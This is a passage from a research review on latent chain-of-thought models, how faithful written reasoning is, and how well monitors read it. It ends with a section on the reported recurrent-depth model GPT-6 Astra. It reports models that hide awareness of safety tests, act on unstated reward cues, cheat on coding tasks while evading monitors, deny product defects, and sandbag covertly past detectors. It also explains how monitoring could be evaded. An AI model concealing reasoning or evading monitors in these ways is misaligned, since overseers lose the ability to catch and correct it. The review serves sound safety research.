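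These effects are large, but the experiment does not show that latent steps caused them. Errors due to the misleading passages rose from 20% after the first round of training, which used only written CoT, to nearly 100% after the second, which introduced latent vectors. But the second round also trained the model on the biased data again. Training a model for just as long on the same data with only written CoT would show which change raised the errors, but Zhang and colleagues report no such control.

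### Which steps affect which

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained and tested their models on the same kinds of problem. They used Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, each with six latent steps, and replaced one latent vector at a time with zeros. This changed 10% to 20% of answers or more on GSM8K in several models, but mostly less than 10% on CommonsenseQA. Some steps, often the middle ones, mattered more than others, and the stronger base models changed their answers less.

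Early answering gave a similar contrast. On CommonsenseQA, models reached most of their correct answers within the first few steps, while on GSM8K new correct answers kept appearing up to the sixth step. This measure counts a question as solved from the first correct answer onwards, even if the model later switches to a wrong one. CommonsenseQA offers five options, so a model that switches between them will get some questions right by luck.

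To map the influence between steps, Li and colleagues overwrote step t and read the model's predictions for the correct answer at a later step s. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

W(t, s) = average over problems of KL(original predictions at s ‖ predictions at s after changing t).

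In written CoT, influence mostly passed from each step to the next. Neighbouring steps accounted for at least 60% of the total, whereas their share would be 33% if influence were spread evenly over the 15 possible pairs. In the latent models, much more of the influence skipped steps, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early step to the last. In the pens problem, the vector for 84 would then affect the final answer directly, rather than by changing the vector for 65.

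Part of the contrast between latent and written CoT may come from what counts as a step in each. A latent vector is the model's next input, so overwriting it affects every layer of the next pass. For written CoT, Li and colleagues treat the top hidden state at the end of a sentence as the step, and in an ordinary transformer that state can affect later text only through the token chosen from it.

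Li and colleagues also tested whether latent vectors can represent two answers at once, using yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently in different runs. Their score is the smaller of the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so it can't exceed 0.5. The score was low from the first step in the model's own predictions, but higher until the last step in those of a probe trained on the vectors. They infer that the vectors still encode the other answer after the model's output has begun to favour one. That may be true, but a probe that can't tell the two answers apart would also score high, because it would give each a probability near 0.5.

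*Scratchpad Thinking* (2025) describes a more regular pattern in CODI, in which even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps operate on them. On the pens problem, the second step might hold 84, the third subtract 19 and the fourth hold 65. Interventions on numerical features did the most damage at even steps, and when the researchers forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after odd steps. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on codi*, also found intermediate answers mainly in the second and fourth vectors. Such comparisons depend on whether the count includes the vector produced by the marker that opens CODI's latent phase.

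Aswal and colleagues found the same alternation when they decoded other models, including Coconut and a GPT-2 model that had learned only written CoT. Decoding a control with pause tokens and no fed-back vectors yielded more of the correct intermediate results than decoding CODI did. CODI's training therefore can't be the only cause of the alternation. But this comparison relied on decoding, so it doesn't show whether the numbers at even steps matter as much in the controls as in CODI.

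Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested whether CODI uses the intermediate results it stores. They corrupted the first operation in a chain, then patched in latent vectors from a clean run. This restored performance, so the model was using what the vectors held. The cycle of storing and computing may depend on the chain's length, because on chains of seven and nine steps CODI kept mainly the later results. If six latent steps alternate between the two, they can store only three numbers, so a longer chain would need another method.

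### Following a model through training

Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, repeated their tests on a series of training snapshots, the "checkpoints" of the title. They first edited the question. Each ProsQA question has two candidate answers, and changing the end of one sentence, such as "Every yumpus is a rempus", can make the other candidate correct. This was possible for 405 of the 500 test questions, and a search program confirmed that the correct answer had changed. Counterfactual responsiveness is the share of the model's originally correct answers that switch to the new correct answer after the edit.

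Responsiveness was 72.5% for the best snapshot of a written-CoT model, 16.6% for Coconut, 3.8% for CODI, and 0.3% for a model that answered without reasoning. In the Coconut run, training replaced one more written step with a latent vector after every five rounds. The last column of this table can be calculated from the counts that Jin and colleagues report.

| Training round | Latent vectors | Original questions correct | Of these, followed the edit |
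|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 53.8% | 79% |
| 10 | 1 | 67.9% | 72% |
| 15 | 2 | 79.5% | 68% |
| 16 | 3 | 83.7% | 38% |
| 20 | 3 | 90.6% | 28% |
| 30 | 5 | 96.8% | 20% |
| 48 | 6 | 96.5% | 17% |

The model improved on the test while responding less to the facts that determine the answer. On edited questions, the final model was right 96.8% of the time when the edit left the answer unchanged and 20.9% when the edit reversed it, much the same pattern as a model that ignored all edits would show.

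Responsiveness fell sharply when the model got its third vector and three-step problems lost their last written step. Those problems also lost the most responsiveness. When Jin and colleagues kept the model at two vectors for six extra rounds, responsiveness stayed between 64% and 69%, then fell to 44% as soon as they added the third. Until a problem becomes fully latent, this model is a hybrid that takes its latent steps first and writes the rest. The results suggest that the written steps kept the model's answer tied to the question.

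Jin and colleagues also replaced all the latent vectors with random noise of the same size. On ProsQA, this changed 13.9% of the answers early in training and none by the end. On GSM8K problems with two answer options, the rate fell from 31.6% to 10.1% over training, but when the model had to produce the number itself, the rate rose from 64.1% to 87.4%. Both formats used the same problems, but each had its own model. A rough estimate may be enough to choose between two options, and a model that loses its vectors still has an even chance of keeping the same letter.

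These results suggested two changes to training. Latent supervision trains each vector to predict the category that the deleted sentence would have reached. Replay mixes in examples from earlier stages so that the model continues to train on writing some steps in words. Jin and colleagues tested the finished models with six latent vectors, and again with two vectors followed by written steps.

| Training | Six vectors: accuracy, responsiveness | Two vectors, then text: accuracy, responsiveness |
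|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.6%, 10.1% | 89.5%, 10.1% |
| Latent supervision | 95.6%, 29.6% | 84.6%, 27.4% |
| Replay | 91.7%, 9.3% | 83.6%, 53.2% |
| Both | 95.8%, 28.2% | 88.0%, 55.5% |

The replay model has the same weights in both columns, yet it followed more than half of the edits when it wrote its later steps and fewer than a tenth when it didn't. Among these studies, this is the best sign that writing can change how a hybrid reasons. However, accuracy was eight points lower, and the result comes from one small model on one task. The standard model did no better when allowed to write, probably because the later part of its training included no written steps.

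### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks. Aswal and colleagues trained separate GPT-2 models on ProsQA and GSM8K, then removed all the latent steps at test time.

| Model | ProsQA, with and without latent steps | GSM8K, with and without latent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0%, 97.8% | 35.7%, 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0%, 80.0% | 41.8%, 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4%, 95.6% | 26.4%, 21.4% |
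| Coconut, with stages of the curriculum mixed | 96.0%, 91.8% | 30.8%, 39.1% |

Coconut appears to ignore its latent steps on ProsQA but to need them for arithmetic, so testing only one of these tasks would be misleading. The last row shows how much the training recipe matters. That model did better at arithmetic without its vectors, probably because the mixed curriculum had kept training it to write out its reasoning, and it went back to doing so.

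The size of a drop can also mislead, because it includes the effect of putting the model in an unfamiliar situation. Coconut scored 7.7% on arithmetic without its vectors, while a GPT-2 model that Hao and colleagues trained to answer without reasoning scored 16.5%. Some of Coconut's drop therefore probably comes from the unfamiliar situation rather than from missing information. The effect is clearer in Jin and colleagues' tests of a CODI model based on Llama. Overwriting the vectors with zeros changed 36.9% of the model's answers on ProsQA, but overwriting them with noise changed 1.4%, and with average vectors 0.4%. A test that used only zeros would make the model seem to depend heavily on its latent steps.

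Li and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing six ways of overwriting a vector in CODI, and found that the same steps stood out each time. That supports their ranking of the steps, but they acknowledge that strong interventions, such as replacing a vector with zeros, may push the model into states that did not occur in training.

Removing a step that the model uses may not change the answer if another vector holds the same result. If two vectors both hold 84, for example, removing either one leaves the answer at 13. This redundancy may help explain why two studies seem to disagree about Coconut and CODI. Li and colleagues removed one vector at a time and found that Coconut's answers generally changed more than CODI's. Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced all six vectors at once, and with their Llama models CODI lost far more accuracy than Coconut. CODI may keep copies of its results in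 several vectors, although the two studies also used different training runs and replacements. Chang and colleagues, who call the early vectors causal hubs, disagree with Li and colleagues about which steps matter most. If the vectors hold overlapping copies, any such ranking would depend on the test.

### Unused or redundant

Removing vectors one at a time doesn't distinguish an unused vector from a redundant one. Researchers would also need to remove them together and prevent the model from working out the answer from the question instead. Suppose two latent vectors might hold 84. After the model forms them normally, the researchers hide the numbers 12 and 7 from every later step. The table shows the expected answer in each case.

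| Test | Neither vector holds 84 | Each vector backs up the other | The question backs up both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one vector | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Remove both vectors | 13 | Wrong | 13 |
| Keep both, hide 12 and 7 | Wrong | 13 | 13 |

The third test shows only that the model can work from the vectors when it has to. To test whether it normally does, researchers could leave the question visible and patch 119 into both vectors. Even if the model still answers 13, a rise in the probability of 20 would show that the vectors contribute. Control runs would need to patch in an unrelated number and hide unrelated parts of the question, because both interventions create unusual inputs, which could affect the answer by themselves.

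Aswal and colleagues ran a test close to this. They gave a model a different question with a different answer, restored the original activations at chosen positions, and measured

recovery = 1 − KL(original ‖ patched) / KL(original ‖ different question).

A value of 1 means that the model behaves as it did on the original question, and 0 means that patching did not help. On arithmetic, restoring a single latent vector helped little, but restoring all of them gave the best recovery for Coconut and CODI, even though the rest of the input still came from the wrong question. Together, the vectors therefore carry a good deal of information. On ProsQA, restoring them recovered almost nothing, which suggests that the model did not use them, not merely that they were redundant. Similarly, when Jin and colleagues exchanged vectors between original and edited ProsQA questions, only 2 of 2,430 answers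 changed.

Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of Coconut's latent vectors is a matter of degree, so the vectors can't be divided simply into used and unused. On ProsQA, they amplified the few directions of each vector to which the model's error was most sensitive, by factors of up to 100. At high factors, this changed the model's answers much more often than amplifying random directions. The result shows that the vectors can affect the answer, but a vector that has to be many times its normal strength to matter probably contributes little in ordinary use.

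### The test that hybrids still need

None of these studies changes a checkpoint that a hybrid has written between latent steps. Jin and colleagues edit the question, and Zhang and colleagues replace a whole chain of one kind or the other. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) come close in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They take hidden states from the written tokens of a CoT solution and patch them into a run that answers the same question directly. This tests what the hidden states of written tokens contain, but only in ordinary models with no latent steps. The main claim for hybrids, that a written checkpoint controls what the model does next, therefore has not been tested directly.

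The experiment would not be difficult. On the pens problem, a hybrid takes some latent steps and writes "84". Researchers could then replace that text, the vectors from the earlier latent steps, or both with their counterparts from the 17-box version, leaving the 12 in the question unchanged.

| Written checkpoint | Earlier vectors | Answer if the model follows the text | Answer if it follows the vectors |
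|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | From the 12-box run | 13 | 13 |
| 119 | From the 12-box run | 20 | 13 |
| 84 | From the 17-box run | 13 | 20 |
| 119 | From the 17-box run | 20 | 20 |

If the model answers 13 in all four rows, it is working from the question and using neither the written checkpoint nor the latent steps. An answer of 13 in the second row alone is harder to interpret, because a capable model might read "119", notice that it doesn't match 12 × 7, and correct it. To check whether the model corrected the text or never used it, researchers could repeat the test with a checkpoint that the model can't easily recompute, such as a value returned by a tool.

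## Whether the written checkpoints tell the truth

A value returned by a tool can also be visible and have little effect. Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, traced the answer to a result that the model had worked out while reading the question. The model relied more on that hidden result than on the tool's output.

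Written reasoning can mislead in three ways. It may omit something that the model represents internally. It may be accurate but have no influence on the answer. Instructions or training may change what the model writes without making its behaviour safer. Most of the evidence comes from models that reason entirely in words, so it shows how reliable written reasoning is without latent steps.

### What the text leaves out

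To find omissions, researchers need a second source of information about the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns a hidden state into a few short passages of English and then tries to rebuild the hidden state from the English alone. It has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives a hidden state h in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
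2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ.

Training minimises the average squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns from this error directly. Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser, giving a higher reward to descriptions that lead to a smaller error. If a hidden state contains "84 pens", leaving the 84 out of the description should make the vector harder to rebuild. The finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

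This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even to be in English. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that starting the NLA from these guesses introduces unknown biases.

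They mainly used the method to find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests without mentioning it. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and flagged the response if any description indicated a test. This flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports individual rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in ordinary use of claude.ai.

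A single flagged token in 50 is enough to flag a response, so if the NLA wrongly indicated a test at one token in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of responses. The low rate in ordinary use suggests that such errors are rare there, but they could be more common on prompts that look like exam questions. The measure can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer responses than the text did, because the 50 tokens often didn't include the short passage where the model mentioned its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the rates only for comparisons.

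The researchers checked the measure by changing how much each situation seemed like a test. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations. They also pushed the model's hidden states towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations in the main experiment. This second check is stronger evidence because the prompt stays the same, although the NLA may partly have been describing the direction they had just added.

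An omission matters most when the missing information affects what the model does. Describing a problem as typical of SWE-bench may only be recognising a format. A small experiment with rewards gives better evidence of an effect. The user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's description, changed "reward" to "penalty", ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's hidden state. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. So the model was using information that its text left out, at least in this artificial case. The researchers could not reproduce the case through Anthropic's public interface.

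### Checking the descriptions

An NLA also needs checking, because its training rewards a description if the right vector can be recovered from it, and this can happen even when the description is inaccurate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes this objection using results from Chalnev's similar system. That system's descriptions picked out the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same states. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that Anthropic's checks show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. This is weaker than showing that the model believes what the description attributes to it.

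The descriptions contain errors. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, Anthropic's NLA was right about general topics 64% of the time, but about specific details such as quotes and numbers only 24% of the time. An NLA is therefore poorly suited to finding out whether a latent step holds 84 or 89. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur over several tokens and confirming them by other means.

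The verbaliser may also rewrite nearby text and add plausible guesses. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests NLAs on models with a secret word, such as "moon", that they may hint at but never write. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbaliser couldn't have copied the word from the text, though it might have guessed some of the words from the hints. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports largely positive results on four models, including that an NLA usually still works after the model it describes is lightly retrained.

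*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter kind of test. One task is to infer the native language of people who wrote essays in English. To check that a correct description adds something beyond what the model says when asked, the researchers also asked it directly, in 32 wordings. Researchers could test a hybrid in the same way by planting a known fact, confirming that the model does not write it at its checkpoints, and seeing whether the NLA recovers it from the latent steps.

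### Damaged reasoning and recovery

To find out whether a model uses its text, researchers can damage the text. In the largest such study, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took correct reasoning from nine open models, cut it off at one of five points, changed it and let the same model continue. They used seven kinds of change:

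- a correct next step written by another model
- a paraphrase of everything so far
- random characters
- an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong step
- a false mathematical fact
- the start of reasoning about another topic

For each damaged chain they sampled eight continuations and counted the model as robust if at least five reached the right answer.

The models nearly always recovered. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and early damage was worse than late damage. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after up to five wrong steps in a row.

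The continuations show that the models took their text into account, because after a change they often wrote something like "Wait, no" and corrected it. Expressions of doubt normally appeared in 15% of sentences, rose right after a change, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Recovering from a wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer in eight of the models and almost five times as long in the ninth.

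On logic problems, adding the single word "Wait" after an early switch to another topic raised the share of robust cases by 20.5 percentage points, though it added at most 3.2 points after the other kinds of early damage. Paraphrasing roughly halved the expressions of doubt, shortened the reasoning in seven of the nine models, and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressing doubt helps models recover, but the paraphrases also changed other aspects of style, so the loss of doubt may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

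Some hybrids write only the parts they need to get exactly right. HybridCoT, for example, keeps the equations and compresses the language around them. If words such as "wait" help a model notice its mistakes, removing them could make it notice fewer, unless the latent steps serve the same purpose.

The study probably overstates how well models recover in general, because it included only problems that every model had solved. Most of the changes also left earlier correct steps in place, so the model could redo the damaged step.

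Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a step without damaging anything. They stop the model before and after the step, sample 50 continuations from each point, and compare how often it reaches its original answer:

advantage = P(same answer, with the step) − P(same answer, before the step).

In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that there might be an error. The first check left the probability unchanged and the second raised it from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42, although the two sentences looked equally important. Language models used as judges identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was possible. Special training helped much more with wrong answers than with right ones.

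This is good evidence that people can't tell from the wording alone which steps changed the outcome, but weaker evidence that the other steps were unused. Suppose a model is almost certain to write "84" next and then answer 13. Writing "84" barely changes the probability of 13, so the step's advantage is close to zero, but the model may still use the number after writing it. Du and colleagues found that larger models, and models in a mode with longer reasoning, more often had a high chance of success from the first step. They take this to mean that the problem is effectively solved before the response begins. But the continuations include written reasoning, so the model may have been sure to find the answer only because it could still write out its reasoning.

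### Text shaped by instructions and training

A model that can control its written reasoning could make it look harmless. In March 2026, OpenAI tested how well models can do this with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that each pair a benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

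Larger models had more control, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one open model, training on mathematics cut the score by a factor of more than ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

Low scores are only partly reassuring, because hiding a motive might only require leaving out one sentence, while writing in lowercase for several pages requires constant attention. OpenAI acknowledges that its tasks are a stand-in for the ability to hide a motive. The scores have also risen, from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, according to Forkast, which cites OpenAI's system card for Astra. OpenAI confirms that Astra has more control over its reasoning and is less likely to write incriminating information in it.

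Training can also change the text of a model that has little control of this kind. Developers try to prevent this by scoring only the final output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways the reasoning can still come to look safer than it should. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Second, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, because the answer depends on the text before it, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning.

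Written reasoning is still useful for monitoring. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitors do better when they can see a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

### Rewarding text that predicts the output

If training can make written reasoning less informative, it may also be able to make it more so. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that helps predict the output. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a question X, reasoning Z and output O, it is

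I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z),

where H is entropy. Suppose a model cheats on a coding task in half of its runs. Before reading the reasoning, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about whether the model will cheat. If the reasoning always settles the question, the mutual information is one bit. If the same reasoning comes before both kinds of run, it is zero.

In practice, Anwar and colleagues sample several runs on one question and compare how well each run's own reasoning predicts its output with how well the reasoning from all the runs predicts that output on average. Suppose an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the reasoning of three other runs. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.3) = 0.98, divided by the output's length. If all four probabilities were 0.3, the reward would be zero. Training concentrates on the runs whose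 reasoning is least informative.

A high score does not guarantee that people can understand the reasoning. A model could begin with "Okay" whenever it was about to cheat and "Right" whenever it wasn't. This would earn the full bit, but a reader would learn nothing from it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* therefore treats mutual information as necessary but not sufficient for monitoring. To discourage private codes, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model if the same reasoning starts to lead to different outputs than before. A model also earns nothing for a good explanation if its output never varies, as when it always answers 13 to the pens problem.

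One experiment started with a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and hide this from a monitor.

| Model | Runs that cheat | Genuine solutions | Cheating that the monitor catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Mutual information reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward and penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

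With the reward and penalty, cheating that the monitor missed fell from about 85% of all runs to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating that remained. Anwar and colleagues also combined the reasoning of one version of the model with the code-writing of the other. The improvement came mainly from the new reasoning, which the old version could already turn into correct code, so in this model the text did influence what followed.

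In a second experiment, a customer-support model had learned to deny product defects. Denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant runs, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%.

The gains were smaller for a model whose reasoning had lost detail because training had rewarded brevity. On GPQA, the method recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the savings in length. The loss was only about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, so the recovery was less than 0.2 points. On AIME, the method recovered 24%. A language model assigned the scores by judging how complete and readable the reasoning was, so they don't show whether the trained model used that reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues applied Du and colleagues' measure, more of the trained model's solutions contained at least one step that mattered, but the increases were within the margin of error.

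### Checkpoints beside a latent channel

Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity assumes that a long calculation has to pass through the text. In a hybrid that keeps its latent vectors, the calculation can also pass through the vectors, and a reward for correct answers doesn't favour either route. If the vectors can carry a lot of information, less of the reasoning may need to go through the checkpoint, and training could gradually turn the checkpoint into a label that has little effect on the answer.

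This is an inference from how the models work, not an experimental result, and the indirect evidence is mixed. HRPO came to rely more on its latent signal during training, and the full-bandwidth transformer tended to write shorter reasoning, but DiffusionGemma's written output was about as easy to monitor as a matching conventional model's. In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and Mariia propose the opposite approach of training a model to stop its forward passes early on easy tokens, which leaves less room for hidden computation. They expect this to improve monitoring but have not shown that it does.

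Anwar and colleagues' reward could counter the problem if it were modified. It checks an output against the reasoning from other runs. If that reasoning included a hybrid's latent vectors, the text could be rewarded for information that only the vectors held. To prevent this, developers would have to keep the vectors fixed and exchange only the text.

To test the inference itself, researchers could train three versions of one model on the same problems and with the same reward. The first would reason only in words, the second would keep its latent vectors after each checkpoint, and the third would delete them. At several stages of training, the researchers would edit the checkpoints to see whether the answers changed accordingly. They would also plant hints in some questions and measure how well a monitor could tell from the text alone whether a hint had decided the answer.

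If the text lost influence only in the version that keeps its vectors, the latent channel would be the likely cause. If it lost influence in both hybrids, the cause might be that they write less, so the comparison should include a text-only model that writes equally short reasoning. The problems would also need to be too long for the model to solve between two checkpoints, so that no version could start over from the question.

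## Evidence from a deployed model: GPT-6 Astra and recurrent depth

Nearly all the hybrids described so far are research models, and most are small. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is a commercial frontier model that reportedly runs some of its layers in a loop before it writes each token. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors. People disagree about how much the loop contributes to this, and about what it means that a leading company has started using one.

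### Eight layers from four

Scott Alexander's 2026 analysis of Astra, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a model with four layers as its example. An ordinary pass runs them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. A looped version can send the output of layer 3 back to layer 2, go through that pair three times, and then finish:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The model has four layers but applies a layer eight times. With a layers outside the loop, b layers inside it and r turns, the number of applications is

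a + b × r,

which here is 2 + 2 × 3 = 8.

Each vector passed around the loop is a latent step, and the token the model picks after the eighth application is a checkpoint. If "12 × 7 = 84" is five tokens long, the model writes it in five runs of eight applications. A looped model that reasons in words therefore alternates between latent steps and checkpoints by design, and needs no gate or entropy rule to decide when to write. Unlike Coconut, it can't postpone writing by taking more latent steps unless its loop has a variable number of applications or shares its cache across them, as MBaert describes.

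Alexander illustrates the safety implications with the example of a harmful plan that takes 1,000 sequential layers of processing. A model with 100 layers needs ten passes, so it has to write at least nine intermediate results in its text. A model with 200 layers needs five passes and writes at least four. A model with 1,000 layers can finish the plan without writing anything. The count is the same whether the model has 200 separate layers or runs 100 layers twice.

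These numbers are minimums. A real model writes far more tokens than it needs, and a reader may not be able to tell what an intermediate result is for.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a technique that improved Astra's performance would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the claim came from an anonymous source who knew about Astra's development and who identified the technique as recurrent depth. "Neuralese" is an informal word for reasoning in vectors that people can't read.

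Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and he gave no number of layers or turns. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's post.

| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| Does Astra loop some of its layers? | Reported by an anonymous source, and not denied by Pachocki |
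| How deep is it? | Within a factor of two of GPT-4, according to Pachocki |
| How many layers and turns does it have? | No figure from Pachocki |
| How does its depth compare with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol? | Pachocki's statement gives no direct comparison |

The last row matters most for explaining why Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, as Alexander guesses, "within a factor of two" covers anything from 60 to 240 layer applications. If Sol had 60 and Astra 240, Pachocki's statement would be true of both models, but Astra would apply four times as many layers between tokens as Sol, the model it replaced. If both had 150, the loop would have added no depth. No public evidence suggests that the difference is as large as fourfold, but a comparison with a model from 2023 can't rule it out.

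The statement does rule out the most extreme designs, if it counts every hidden path from token to token. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a summary of the debate that predates Astra, uses "neuralese" only for models that can perform more than 10,000 heavy operations in a row, such as matrix multiplications, without passing through text.

The post counts five such operations per layer, so Qwen3-235B, an open model with 94 layers, performs 470. At 240 layer applications, Astra would perform about 1,200, or roughly an eighth of the threshold.

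### Less reasoning on the page

Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI acknowledged a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models in Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies the model. OpenAI used three kinds of monitor. One saw only the prompt and the written reasoning, another saw the prompt and the model's actions, and a third saw everything. Performance fell the most for the monitor that relied on written reasoning, partly because Astra writes less of it.

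Astra sometimes wrote even less when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring its reasoning. According to Financial Express's *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls and no written reasoning. The calls were the only checkpoints in those runs.

Earlier scores on CoT-Control, which measures a model's control over its reasoning, are evidence against the loop being the only cause of Astra's greater control. On reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 1.7%, according to Financial Express, and Sol's 16.1% was more than nine times as high. The press reports connect recurrent depth with Astra, so if Sol has no loop, something else caused the earlier rise.

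Astra's results are more striking when it reasons without writing any text. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put Astra's no-CoT time horizon in mathematics at about 30 minutes, measured by how long the problems would take a person. The Institute had little time for testing, and it warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. Understanding AI also cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without CoT were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. With that odds ratio, Astra would solve about 68% of the tasks if Fable solved 20%, and about 90% if Fable solved half.

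One of OpenAI's tests bears on whether Astra's text still works as a checkpoint. Researchers asked the model to solve a mathematical side task while working on something else, and to keep the side task hidden. Astra could solve such tasks, but a monitor that had full access and was told to look for irrelevant mathematics always caught it. OpenAI concluded that Astra can't hide reasoning it needs to write down. This supports Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity, even for a model that reportedly has a loop.

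The conclusion doesn't extend to every harmful task. To weaken a program while appearing to repair it, a model needs to work out how the program functions, but it can write that part openly because an honest model would write the same thing. Only the decision to weaken the program has to stay unwritten, and that may take very little computation. The monitor in the mathematics test also knew what to look for.

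OpenAI was less confident about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. When researchers instructed Astra to sandbag covertly, it could evade even monitors designed to detect sandbagging, and OpenAI judged that it probably could not reliably catch such behaviour.

Astra's better results on other safety tests may also reflect weaker monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring raised about half as many higher-severity flags for Astra as for Sol, according to Financial Express. Astra may behave better, but a monitor that reads reasoning will also raise fewer flags if the reasoning reveals less, so the count alone can't show that Astra's behaviour improved.

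### Separating the causes

In September, OpenAI attributed the decline mainly to greater intelligence. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), published five days after The Information's report, Pachocki listed three causes, and recurrent depth was not among them. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes the boundary between supervised and unsupervised text less clear. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, improved pretraining makes them more capable without written reasoning.

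Two months later, OpenAI published a more systematic investigation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It examines how four factors affect no-CoT capability, which determines how much a model can leave out of its text, and CoT controllability, which determines how far it can shape the text it does write.

| Influence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Models with lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, reason better without CoT |
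| Architecture | Some changes improve reasoning without CoT |
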